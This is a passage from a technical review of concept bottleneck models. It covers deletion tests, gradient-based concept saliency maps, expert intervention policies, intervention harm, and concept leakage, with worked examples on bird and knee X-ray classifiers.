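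In one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few concepts were removed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that a small set of concepts contributes to every decision, and they take the collapse as further evidence that the contributions are faithful. But accuracy could also have collapsed because these concepts were always active during training, so removing them puts the network in a state it has not seen. When the researchers repeated the test without removing these concepts, their contribution measure still outperformed the alternatives, so its advantage does not depend on them.

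### Keeping or removing a handful of concepts

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the concepts that contribute most to a prediction with randomly chosen ones. Their model turns both the image and each class name into concept scores, multiplies each concept's two scores to get its contribution, and adds up the five largest contributions. The sufficiency test keeps only the top contributors, which should leave accuracy high, and the comprehensiveness test removes them, which should lower it. The random controls keep or remove the same number of concepts, drawn from those with positive contributions.

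| Dataset (full accuracy) | Number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (81.7%) | 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| | 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| | 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| CUB (76.5%) | 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| | 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| | 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

The rows for one and three concepts are good evidence that the contributions identify what the model uses. Keeping the top five is weak evidence, because the model adds up only five products per class, so the predicted class loses nothing. The random control is strict, because a prediction typically has only about ten contributing concepts, so a random choice often includes some of the top ones.

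Each contribution is gradient times input, apart from the normalisation of the scores and the choice of the five largest products. The result therefore supports gradient-times-input maps on a model that is close to linear. One weakness is that the control matches the number of removed concepts but not the size of the change. The top concepts tend to have larger scores, so zeroing them also moves the input further from what the model usually receives.

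### Concept rows that no bird has

In a deletion curve, the crow loses its wing colour, then its bill shape, its belly colour and every other concept, until *f* receives a row of zeros. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), for two reasons. It is unclear which value removes a concept completely without affecting the others, and a nonlinear model may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. Someone could also alter a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide what it relies on.

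With a linear *f*, removing a concept has the same effect on the logit even when the row of scores is unfamiliar, but the prediction can still be odd. For example, when every score is zero, the predicted species depends only on the constants.

Shi and colleagues' results show how hard it is to isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They set to zero every concept that their automatic labels did not list as present, which should do little harm if the labels are right. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 50.7% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 52.5% on CUB. However, their labelling tool had checked only a list of concepts associated with each image's class. When people examined a sample of strongly active concepts outside this list, they found that 73% were visible in the image. Zeroing the concepts therefore deleted real information as well as creating unfamiliar inputs, and the drop in accuracy does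 not show how much each contributed.

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test that doesn't remove concepts. For each class, they multiply every concept's strength by its importance, add up the results and compare the sum with the model's actual logit. They also compare the resulting probabilities, using an error that ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. When they replaced the correct importance values with random ones, the reconstruction's top class still matched the model's for 97.5% of images, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.86. An older measure gave the random values a perfect score because it didn't use the importance values.

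They then applied their test to seven methods that extract concepts from ordinary image classifiers. With five concepts per class, even the best method had a probability error of 0.195. Another matched the top class for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.63, so agreement on the top class is a weak test of an explanation. They did not run deletion tests, so the case against those tests rests on argument and on earlier work with pixels.

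Reconstruction is less useful for checking a map of *f*. Any linear label predictor passes, since its weights times the concept scores reproduce the logits up to the constants. For a nonlinear *f*, maps that satisfy completeness do better on the test. In the five-concept example, IG adds up to the full 8.5 and gradient times input to 3.5, but only gradient times input correctly predicts the effect of removing a single concept. To find out how the prediction changes without the yellow belly, a user still has to remove that concept.

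One of the four main ways to make removal more realistic is to retrain. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test for pixel maps that trains a new model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In a CBM this takes little compute, because only *f* needs retraining.

A model retrained after concepts are removed can compensate for their loss. Shi and colleagues reduced their list of 370 CUB concepts to the 50 with the highest average scores for the class names. The original model's accuracy fell to 10%, while a model retrained on those 50 concepts reached 39%. Retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not what the original *f* relied on. On CUB it could even make almost every concept look dispensable, because eight yes-or-no concepts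 have 256 combinations, enough in principle to tell 200 species apart.

The unfamiliar rows created by removing concepts may not always need a remedy. On ImageNet, Shi and colleagues removed 2,751 of 4,751 concepts without retraining, and accuracy stayed at 81.8%. A model retrained on the remaining 2,000 did slightly worse, at 80.4%.

ROAD ("remove and debias") fills in the missing values instead. It estimates missing pixels from the surrounding image, and we could similarly predict a removed concept score from the other scores. This suits the knee model, where ten graded concepts vary from patient to patient and a plausible value for the bone spur score can differ from the actual one. It works badly on CUB with species-level annotations. The other 111 concepts often identify the species, which determines the missing value, so the imputed score equals the original and the concept appears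 to have no effect. ROAD's developers also found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. The species-dependent order in *CBM-Bench* may cause the same problem in a concept layer.

A third remedy changes whole groups of concepts, and D'Amicantonio and Bondarev apply it to six models that detect unusual events in surveillance video. They describe each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, remove every chain that leads to an outcome, and use a generative model to produce video features that fit what is left. As a control, they remove the same number of random items. Removing the outcome chains changed all six detectors' scores far more than the random removals did, although both altered the features by about the same amount. They trained the generator only to reconstruct features, because training it to make the removals look different could create the contrast the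 experiment was meant to measure.

Concept lists such as CUB's already contain natural groups, such as wing colours. Setting all wing colours to zero together still leaves a bird without a wing colour, but replacing "black wing" with "brown wing" gives *f* a much more plausible row. The result then shows only how the prediction depends on black as opposed to brown. Using groups also accounts for concepts that can stand in for each other, provided they are in the same group. Grouping by body part would separate yellow belly from yellow breast. For bird models, using groups seems the most practical of the remedies that leave the trained model unchanged, and the matched random control needs only a few more runs of *f*.

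The remaining option is to make removal part of training. Madsen and colleagues train their language model on text with masked words, so a masked word is a familiar input when they measure what each word contributes. For changes to concepts, they require only that the new values stay within the range seen in training. That requirement is too weak for a CBM because the crow with no wing colour is still a new combination, although 0 is a familiar value for every wing colour.

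A CBM could follow the masked-word approach more closely. We could store present concepts as 1, absent ones as −1 and unknown ones as 0, and randomly set some scores to 0 while training *f*. Removing a concept would then mean marking it as unknown, which *f* would have learned to handle. Gradient times input would estimate the effect of that change. However, this training would produce a different model. If either yellow feature may be missing, training encourages *f* to divide its weight between them, so the new map does not explain the predictions of a label predictor trained without masking.

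## Correcting concepts and comparing with the map

A user can replace a concept's predicted value with its true value, rather than remove the concept, to try to fix a wrong prediction. A user with time for only a few corrections could use a saliency map to choose which concepts to correct first. Several studies have tried this on trained models and measured how much the corrections improved accuracy. That improvement depends on more than whether the map is faithful.

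### How to write in the right answer

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates an intervention into a policy, which selects the concept, and a strategy, which sets its new value. For hard scores and probabilities, the new value is 0 or 1. For logits, researchers usually follow Koh and colleagues in using the 5th or 95th percentile of the training logits.

Suppose *g* gives "black wing" a probability of 77%, which is a logit of 1.2, and the two percentiles are −6 and 5.

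| What *f* receives | Score before | Change if the wing is black | Change if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard score | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability | 0.77 | +0.23 | −0.77 |
| Logit | 1.2 | +3.8 | −7.2 |

Confirming that the wing is black changes nothing in the hard model, but it moves the logit by 3.8. If *g* had been more certain, with a logit of 7, the same confirmation would lower the logit to 5. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) points out that replacing logits this way can make predictions worse even when the old and new values agree about the concept.

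We can use a gradient map to predict the effect of any correction by multiplying the gradient by the change in the concept's score. This prediction is exact for a logit when *f* is linear.

Koh and colleagues introduced these interventions in 2020, simulating an expert who always knows the true value. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, ranked by how much correcting each one alone improved accuracy on a separate set of X-rays. On bird photographs, they corrected whole groups of concepts, such as all wing colours, in random order, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain.

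Two results from Koh and colleagues show that responding well to corrections is a separate property from having an easily explained *f*. In a joint knee model trained with little weight on concept accuracy (*λ* = 0.01), corrections slightly raised the error. When they replaced the multilayer *f* of the knee model with a linear one, corrections became less effective, although accuracy beforehand was similar. They could not explain this. Users would therefore gain less from correcting the linear model, even though its maps are exact.

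### A gradient map as a guide to corrections

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) makes the closest direct comparison. One of its selection rules, CCTP ("contribution of concept on target prediction"), is gradient times input, with absolute values summed over all classes. In the table, *cᵢ* is the probability that *g* gives concept *i*, *fₘ* is the output for class *m*, and *y* is the predicted distribution over classes. *y*₀ and *y*₁ are the distributions after setting the concept to 0 or 1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

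| Rule | Score for concept *i* | Passes through *f* for *k* concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random number | 1 |
| UCP, uncertainty | highest when *cᵢ* is closest to ½ | 1 |
| CCTP, contribution | Σₘ abs(*cᵢ* × ∂*fₘ*/∂*cᵢ*) | 3 |
| ECTP, expected change | (1 − *cᵢ*) × KL(*y*₀, *y*) + *cᵢ* × KL(*y*₁, *y*) | 2*k* + 2 |
| LCP, concept error | abs(*cᵢ* − true value) | 1 |

ECTP runs *f* with the concept off and on, and weights each result by the probability *g* assigns to that value. LCP needs the true concept values, so it serves only as a reference. Another rule, which selects concepts by how much correcting them should reduce uncertainty about the label, did worse than random selection on sequential and joint bird models.

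For a bird model with 112 concepts, ECTP takes 226 passes through *f* and CCTP takes three. Shin and colleagues timed one pass at about 0.03 milliseconds, so ECTP needs about 7 milliseconds. A human annotator needs about 0.7 seconds to label one concept, a hundred times as long, so using the gradient saves almost no time overall. In simulations, ECTP lost its advantage over random selection only when a correction took little time compared with running the model, a condition the researchers consider unrealistic.

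On CUB, correcting 20 randomly chosen concepts lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points, while correcting 20 chosen by UCP lowered it by more than 16. Halving the error took 43 random corrections but only 12 with UCP. CCTP also beat random selection when the researchers corrected concepts one at a time. When they corrected whole groups of related concepts, CCTP did no better than random selection, while UCP halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups, compared with 11 for random selection. They scored each group by averaging its members' scores, and suspect that this loses information that CCTP needs.

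The other real dataset was SkinCon, with 3,230 photographs of skin conditions that the model classifies as benign or malignant from 22 concepts. ECTP led there too, although its advantage over random selection was smaller than on CUB. It also did well on synthetic data. LCP did exceptionally well on every dataset, which shows how much a user would gain from knowing where *g* is wrong.

Later comparisons were less favourable to the gradient. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) trained bird models with a linear *f* on clean concept labels and on labels with random errors. UCP consistently beat both random selection and the gradient-based CCTP. With clean labels, ten random corrections raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8%, while ten chosen by UCP raised it to 87.0%.

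Shen and colleagues tested a linear rule, a different version of gradient times input. It multiplies each concept's score by its weight for every class, takes absolute values and ranks the concepts by how much these values vary across classes. Their alternative approximates *f* by a sum of small decision trees and uses them to choose combinations of up to three concepts to correct. On CUB, correcting the concepts chosen with the trees improved accuracy far more than correcting those chosen by the linear rule. The researchers also labelled the concepts of some news articles and restaurant reviews that a model had misclassified. On these texts, the linear rule was worse than random selection at finding corrections that fixed the prediction.

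The formula may explain the bird model's result. The *f* in that experiment receives logits, and a concept with a probability of one half has a logit of zero. Gradient times input therefore gives zero to the concept that *g* is least sure about, whatever its weight, and large values to concepts that *g* is sure about. This is nearly the reverse of UCP. Taking absolute values before measuring the variation causes another problem. A concept that adds 2 to the goldfinch's logit and subtracts 2 from the warbler's separates the two birds better than most concepts do, but the rule ranks it last because its absolute contributions are equal.

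The text models don't take logits, so their result needs another explanation. In one case, a model gave a four-star restaurant review five stars because it put too much weight on the concept "customer expectations", which the review did not mention. Only the tree method suggested that concept. It also suggested two others, and correcting all three fixed the rating.

### Influence and the chance of an error

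Correcting a concept helps only if the concept influences the prediction and *g* predicted it incorrectly. A concept saliency map can show at most whether the concept influences the prediction. The goldfinch model with 0/1 coding illustrates the difference. Suppose *g* gives the following probabilities for a photograph, and that they are well calibrated, so concepts given a probability of 30% are present 30% of the time.

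| Concept | Probability | Weight | Gradient times input | Expected size of the change after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.99 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.04 |
| Red wing | 0.30 | −1.5 | −0.45 | 0.63 |
| Black wing | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The last column averages over the two possible answers. The red wing score has a 30% chance of rising by 0.7, which lowers the logit by 1.05, and a 70% chance of falling by 0.3, which raises the logit by 0.45. The average size of the change in the logit is 0.3 × 1.05 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.63.

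A user following gradient times input would correct the yellow belly first, but that correction will almost certainly confirm what *g* already predicted. UCP would select the black wing, which is the most uncertain concept but has little influence. Correcting the red wing is likely to change the logit most. The map is still exact, because setting the yellow belly to zero would lower the logit by 1.98, but the user needs to know how much a correction is likely to change the logit.

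A poor result for CCTP is therefore only weak evidence that a map is unfaithful, and a good result would not prove that it is faithful, because a ranking can do well without using any information about *f*. UCP halved the error with 12 corrections, but it depends only on the output of *g*, so its ranking for a photograph would stay the same if someone replaced *f* with a different label predictor.

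Skirzyński and colleagues combine influence and uncertainty in the system that checks Sudoku boards. When the model is too unsure to decide about a board, a person verifies its concepts one at a time, starting with the highest value of

*q*(1 − *q*) × abs(*h*₁ − *h*₀) / cost.

*q* is the probability of the concept that *g* predicts, and *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the label probabilities with the concept set to 1 and 0. The difference between *h*₁ and *h*₀ is a flip effect, measured by running *f*. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when *q* is one half and zero when *q* is 0 or 1. If the output is linear in the concept and all costs are 1, this score is exactly half the expected change in the last column of the table. After each correction, the system recomputes the label probability, and it stops once the model's confidence is high enough.

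CCTP has further weaknesses as a guide to corrections. In Shin and colleagues' models, *f* is linear, so the CCTP score is the concept's probability times the sum of its absolute weights. If *g* misses a red wing and gives it a probability of 0.02, CCTP ranks it near the bottom, even though correcting it would change the logit by about 1.5. This happens because gradient times input measures the effect of lowering the concept's probability to zero, while the correction raises it. The sum over classes also increases the score of a concept that raises every species' logit by the same amount, even though this has no effect on the prediction.

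Two additional experiments by Shin and colleagues fit this account. In one, photographs shared a budget of corrections, so a rule could concentrate on the difficult ones. Most rules improved, but CCTP barely did, which the researchers attribute to its using the same weights for every photograph. In the other, they varied the share of absent concepts in synthetic data. CCTP worked best when most concepts were absent and only a few contributed to the prediction, and it got worse as the share of absent concepts approached one half.

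UCP can fail because it assumes that *g*'s uncertainty is high when its predictions are wrong. On synthetic data with very noisy inputs or very diverse concepts within a class, UCP performed worse than the other rules. Shin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is only weakly related to error once *g* becomes very inaccurate.

The concepts with the most influence can also be the ones most prone to error. When Park and colleagues added random errors to the training labels, about 23% of the bird concepts lost more accuracy than average. In 189 of 200 species, the five concepts with the largest absolute weights all belonged to this vulnerable group. Correcting just one of the most vulnerable concepts raised accuracy by around 10 points at error rates of 20% and 30%. A species' largest weights would therefore have been a reasonable guide to which concepts to correct. CCTP still performed worse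 than UCP on these models, perhaps because it sums over all species and multiplies by the current score.

The benefit of a correction can also come from outside *f*. When a user corrects one concept, the model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* updates its other concept predictions, as does a stochastic CBM, while a hard CBM changes only the corrected score. After five corrections chosen by uncertainty, accuracy on CUB was 96.9% for the latent class model, 87.5% for the stochastic CBM and 76.8% for the hard CBM. A map of *f* holds the other concepts fixed, so the bar for a corrected concept leaves out the effect of those updates. The user can still predict the total change from the map by entering all the new scores.

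We can test the map directly by comparing outputs instead of accuracies. If the red wing is absent, correcting its score from 0.30 to 0 should raise the goldfinch logit by 0.45, according to the map. Running *f* shows whether it does. Repeating this for every correction in an experiment would give a distribution of errors to compare with the tolerance ξ. None of the studies above reports this comparison. It would only confirm the algebra for a linear *f*, but for a multilayer *f*, like the one in the knee model, it would show how well gradients predict the effects of experts' actual corrections.

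### Corrections that make predictions worse

Accuracy after a correction also depends on the data and on what counts as a correct value. Shin and colleagues selected bird photographs for which *g* had predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but each one increased the error, which reached more than seven times its original level.

The cause was a common procedure for handling body parts that aren't visible. If a photograph doesn't show the wings, the procedure sets every wing colour to zero. But *g* learns from labels that describe the whole species, so it may correctly predict black wings for a black tern even when the wings are hidden. The "correction" then deletes this information. Koh and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix. Its purpose was to keep the simulated expert from using information that isn't in the photograph.

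Correcting a concept's score to zero is the same as removing the concept, and gradient times input predicts the effect well. If "black wing" has a score of 1 and a weight of 2 for the black tern, setting the score to zero lowers the tern's logit by 2, as the map indicates. A researcher who judged the map by whether this correction helped would reject the map even though it had correctly predicted the harm.

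The species-level labels create another problem. With these labels, correcting all of a bird's concepts reduces the error on CUB to 0%, because the corrected row is the one that *f* learned for that species. The simulated expert in effect reveals part of the answer. Some black terns in the photographs have white underparts, although the majority label for the species is black. For these birds, a correction helps only if it changes the underparts to black, which is false for the bird in the photograph.

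When Shin and colleagues used the original labels for individual photographs, corrections chosen at random or by UCP didn't reduce the error. Even LCP, which uses *g*'s actual errors, helped less than before, and the error started to rise again after about ten corrections. The figures of 43 and 12 corrections therefore apply when every bird of a species has the same concepts.

On SkinCon, correcting concepts raised the average error of sequential and joint models, regardless of the rule used to select the concepts. Even after every concept was corrected, the error stayed around 29% in the main comparison, so the 22 concepts leave out much of what distinguishes malignant from benign conditions. The joint model had a low error before any correction. Shin and colleagues suspect that its soft scores contained additional information about the diagnosis, which the corrections overwrote. A faithful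 map of the joint model's *f* could therefore give a long bar to a score whose correction makes the diagnosis worse.

A correction can make a prediction worse even if *f* is linear, has the right weights and receives no hidden information. Suppose a knee's severity is the number of problems it has out of two, bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The knee has a bone spur and a normal joint space, but *g* predicts no spur and a narrow joint space. The output is 1, which is correct because the errors cancel. If a radiologist corrects only the spur, the output rises to 2. Correcting the joint space as well returns it to 1, and the map is exact at every step.

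### A proof that the harm has no limit

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define intervention harm as the average loss after a correction minus the average loss before it. They call it endpoint harm if the user has corrected every concept and partial harm if some remain uncorrected. They study hybrid CBMs, in which *f* also receives a side channel that stays fixed while the user corrects the named concepts.

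They prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm, even when *g* is rarely wrong and the model meets two conditions that earlier work had proposed for harmless leakage. The model meets one condition exactly and the other as closely as desired.

The proof constructs a model in which the side channel can be interpreted only together with the concept score. For example, a bone spur adds 1 to a knee's true severity and a cyst adds 3, but "cyst" is missing from the concept list. The side channel is 1 if either *g* predicts a spur or the knee has a cyst, but not both. The label predictor detects the cyst by comparing the spur score with the side channel, and adds 3 if they differ.

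Suppose a knee has both a spur and a cyst, so its true severity is 4, and *g* misses the spur.

| | Spur score | Side channel | Spur term | Cyst term | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The correction fixes the spur term but makes the cyst term wrong, because the side channel was computed with the wrong spur score and *f* now combines it with the right one. This happens whenever *g* is wrong about the spur. If *g* is wrong for 10% of knees, correcting the spur score raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. We can make the harm as large as we like by replacing the 3 in the example with a larger number.

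The correction is nevertheless an accurate probe of *f*. If *c* is the spur score and *z* the side channel, we can write the label predictor as

*c* + 3 × (*c* + *z* − 2*cz*).

The gradient of *f* with respect to *c* is 4 − 6*z*, which is −2 for this knee. The map has a negative bar for the bone spur, and adding the spur lowers the output from 3 to 1, a change of −2. The map therefore meets the definition of faithfulness for this correction with no error. Running *f* confirms the negative sign, although a radiologist might think it was wrong because spurs make arthritis worse. It also shows that *f* uses the spur score partly to read the side channel, whether or not it should.

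### Training a model so that corrections help

Verghese and colleagues then tested two additions to the training loss. The first, proposed in earlier work, is the label loss after correcting all the concepts. The second is their own monotonic penalty. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then one more, and add any increase in the label loss from that last correction to the training loss. The penalty adjusts *f* and the side channel but not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce it by changing its concept predictions.

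Their synthetic data had five listed concepts and between two and fifteen unlisted ones that also affected the label. With five concepts, they could test all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 orders of correction. Without either addition, 84% of the orders were harmful. The first addition made correcting all five concepts beneficial, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding the monotonic penalty reduced the largest harm from these partial corrections by up to 99.7%. On its own, the penalty was less effective at preventing harm from correcting all five concepts.

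The CUB experiment used 80 different lists of 50 concepts each and 512 random orders of correction. Endpoint harm was 0.0198 without either addition and −0.0019 with the first. The next table shows the further effect of the monotonic penalty.

| Training | Average of the largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful step along the way | Accuracy without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after full correction | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
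| The same, with the monotonic penalty | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The 91.2% is high partly because an order counts as harmful if the average loss exceeds its starting value at any intermediate point, however slightly. The largest increases were small. The penalty nearly removed these increases, although about half of the orders still had a harmful step. In both the synthetic and the bird data, harm was greater when the listed concepts left out more of the information needed to predict the label.

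The experiments corrected concepts in random order, while real users would probably follow a policy such as UCP. Verghese and colleagues also note that some intermediate rows may be implausible combinations of concepts, which resembles the problem with deletion tests. The penalty rewards a fall in the loss, so it doesn't train *f* to be smooth or to have gradients that predict large changes. A model trained this way could be safer to correct but still have misleading maps.

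### Responses to right and wrong corrections

We can learn as much about what *f* does from a wrong correction as from a right one, since both replace a score and change the output. Park and colleagues deliberately gave their bird models wrong concept values. A few wrong values reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained on clean labels, but much more in models trained on noisy labels. A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that *f* ignores those concepts, because a logit can change substantially without changing the predicted species.

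In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) applied right and wrong corrections to a standard CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM) and their own LDCBM, using CUB and collections of animal and face photographs. The LDCBM is a standard CBM with an extra training term that encourages the image features in *g* to form separate groups.

On CUB, right corrections improved the LDCBM's accuracy almost as much as the standard CBM's, and improved the CEM's less. When all corrections were wrong, the LDCBM lost more accuracy than the CEM. The results on the other datasets were similar. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that responds strongly to both right and wrong corrections probably depends more on its concept values and less on information that bypasses them. They call this responsiveness and caution that it does not directly measure leakage. Each curve comes from a single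 training run.

They also link responsiveness to their "concept integrity score", which measures whether the features that support a concept belong together and are concentrated in one group. The evidence for this link is weak. The standard CBM scored lower than the LDCBM on all three datasets, yet it gained at least as much from right corrections. On the face photographs, it also gained more than the CEM despite a lower score (0.341 against 0.367).

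A simpler explanation for the CEM's weak response is its design. For each concept, *g* computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so *f* still receives information about the bird even when the correction is wrong. In a standard CBM, the correction replaces the only number that *f* receives for that concept.

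## Leakage: when a concept score carries more than its concept

Suppose two bird species both have yellow wings. A jointly trained CBM gives "yellow wing" a score of 0.97 for photographs of the first species and 0.91 for photographs of the second. Every other concept score is the same for both. The label predictor *f* is linear, and the first species' logit minus the second's is

100 × (yellow wing score) − 94.

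The difference is 3 for a bird of the first species and −3 for a bird of the second. If these are the only two candidates, the model gives the correct species a probability of 95% every time, using a gap of 0.06 between two scores that both mean "yes".

A concept saliency map of this *f* is exactly right. The gradient for "yellow wing" is 100, so lowering the score from 0.97 to 0.91 should reduce the difference by 6, and it does. But a user would be wrong to conclude that the model chose the first species because of its yellow wings, since the other species has yellow wings too. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this mistake, because it is still 100%.

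Changing the baseline doesn't help. Measured from the average score of 0.94, "yellow wing" contributes 3 for the first species and −3 for the second. A chart like Park's, which marks below-average concepts with "NOT", would show "NOT yellow wing" as a reason for the second species, next to a "yellow wing" probability of 0.91.

### Side channels

The same information could reach *f* by a separate path. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a linear *f* that receives the named concepts and one unnamed unit. If that unit encodes the label, *f* can ignore the concepts. A saliency map over the named concepts would then be accurate but blank or nearly blank.

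With a linear *f*, a user can detect this omission by adding the named concepts' contributions to the constant. If the sum differs from the logit, the difference came through the side channel, and the chart can show it as an extra bar. The yellow-wing model passes this test because its leaked information is part of the "yellow wing" bar.

Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by running it normally and then with the side channel cut off from the input. In the second run, they average the predictions over side-channel values from the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs that get the same predicted label in both runs. With 1,000 test inputs, the inequality they use gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, not the 2 points stated in their example. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy depended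 heavily on their side channels, and that penalising disagreement between the two runs reduced this dependence.

### How researchers found the problem

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts an early experiment in which a CBM had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers then removed all 3s and 4s from the data. Both concepts were now absent from every image, so their true values gave no information about the label, but the model still got about 69% right, where guessing would get about 50%. Even though neither a 7 nor an 8 is a 3, *g* can give them slightly different scores for that concept. Margeloiu and colleagues' X-ray models with a single concept pointed to the same problem.

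Rounding the scores removes such small differences, but not every leak. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite a 2021 finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones. This can happen when *g* makes systematic mistakes. If it answered "no" to "yellow wing" for the second species only, even the rounded score would separate the two birds. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report the finding the other way round, with hard concepts leaking more. That can't be true when the hard concepts are just rounded soft scores, because rounding never adds information.

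To reduce leakage, Havasi and colleagues (2022) passed only hard concepts to *f* and introduced the autoregressive CBM to model how the concepts depend on each other. They also proposed a side channel, a separate path for information that *f* needs but the concept list lacks. With this path, the model is less likely to encode that information in the concept scores.

### Measuring the extra information

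Most leakage measures use two quantities from information theory. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the average number of bits needed to identify the label *y*. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *y*) is the number of those bits saved by knowing *a*.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals. If *cⱼ* is the true value of concept *j* and *ĉⱼ* is its score, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of that concept is

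CTLⱼ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉⱼ*; *y*) − *I*(*cⱼ*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

If four species are equally common, identifying one takes 2 bits of information. If two of them have yellow wings, knowing whether the wings are yellow provides 1 of those bits. Suppose the yellow-wing score is 0.97 for one yellow-winged species, 0.91 for the other, and 0.05 for both of the remaining species. The score then identifies each yellow-winged species but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other two, so it provides 1.5 bits on average. The CTL is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25.

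Parisini and colleagues average the CTL over all concepts to score a model. If "yellow wing" were the only leaking concept out of 112, the average would be about 0.002, so each concept's own value is more useful for interpreting a map. A second measure, interconcept leakage, is how much better the scores predict one another than the true concepts predict one another.

They then trained pairs of models that scored nearly the same on ordinary accuracy measures. The last column gives the accuracy of a label predictor *f* trained on true concepts minus that of the model's own *f*, when both receive the true concepts as input.

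| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | probabilities, *λ* = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| | logits, *λ* = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Flat shapes | logits, *λ* = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | logits, *λ* = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3D shapes | probabilities, *λ* = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
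| | probabilities, *λ* = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

The last model predicts every concept and every label correctly, but loses two thirds of its accuracy when its concept scores are replaced by the correct answers. In each pair, the leakage scores were higher for the leakier model. Across a larger set of models, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost was 0.72 on CUB and 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions. For hard CBMs trained independently, both leakage scores were close to zero.

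Leakage was higher when *λ* was low, when *f* received logits instead of probabilities, and when the concept list was incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread. Spread is not on the concept list, so the model may encode it in the "tumour grade" score. A map would then show a long bar for the grade.

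The other cause they identify is an *f* that is too simple. This matters because linear label predictors are the ones whose maps are exact. When the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts, linear models leaked more in seven of nine comparisons. In the earlier XOR example, a knee is asymmetric when it has exactly one spur. No linear *f* can compute this rule from the true concepts, but an *f* that predicts "asymmetric" when *ĉ*₁ + *ĉ*₂ − 1.25 is positive can succeed if *g* adjusts the scores.

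| Spurs | Inner score | Outer score | Output of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Inner only | 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Outer only | 0.49 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.23 |

Every score is on the correct side of ½, and all four predictions are right. A second spur makes the knee symmetric, but that part of the rule is hidden in *g*. The gradient map gives each spur a weight of 1, which is exact for *f* but wrongly suggests that every additional spur makes the knee more asymmetric. Debot and Marra point out the same incentive in a model with a linear *f* and a side channel, which needs the side channel to compute this function even when its concept list is complete.

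CTL also misses information that bypasses the scores. If the unnamed unit in Debot and Marra's first example encodes the label, every named concept can still have a CTL of zero.

### Two other leakage measures

Makonnen and colleagues measure all the concepts together. Their quantity, which *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* also uses, is

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

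the number of bits that the scores save for someone who already knows every true concept. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together.

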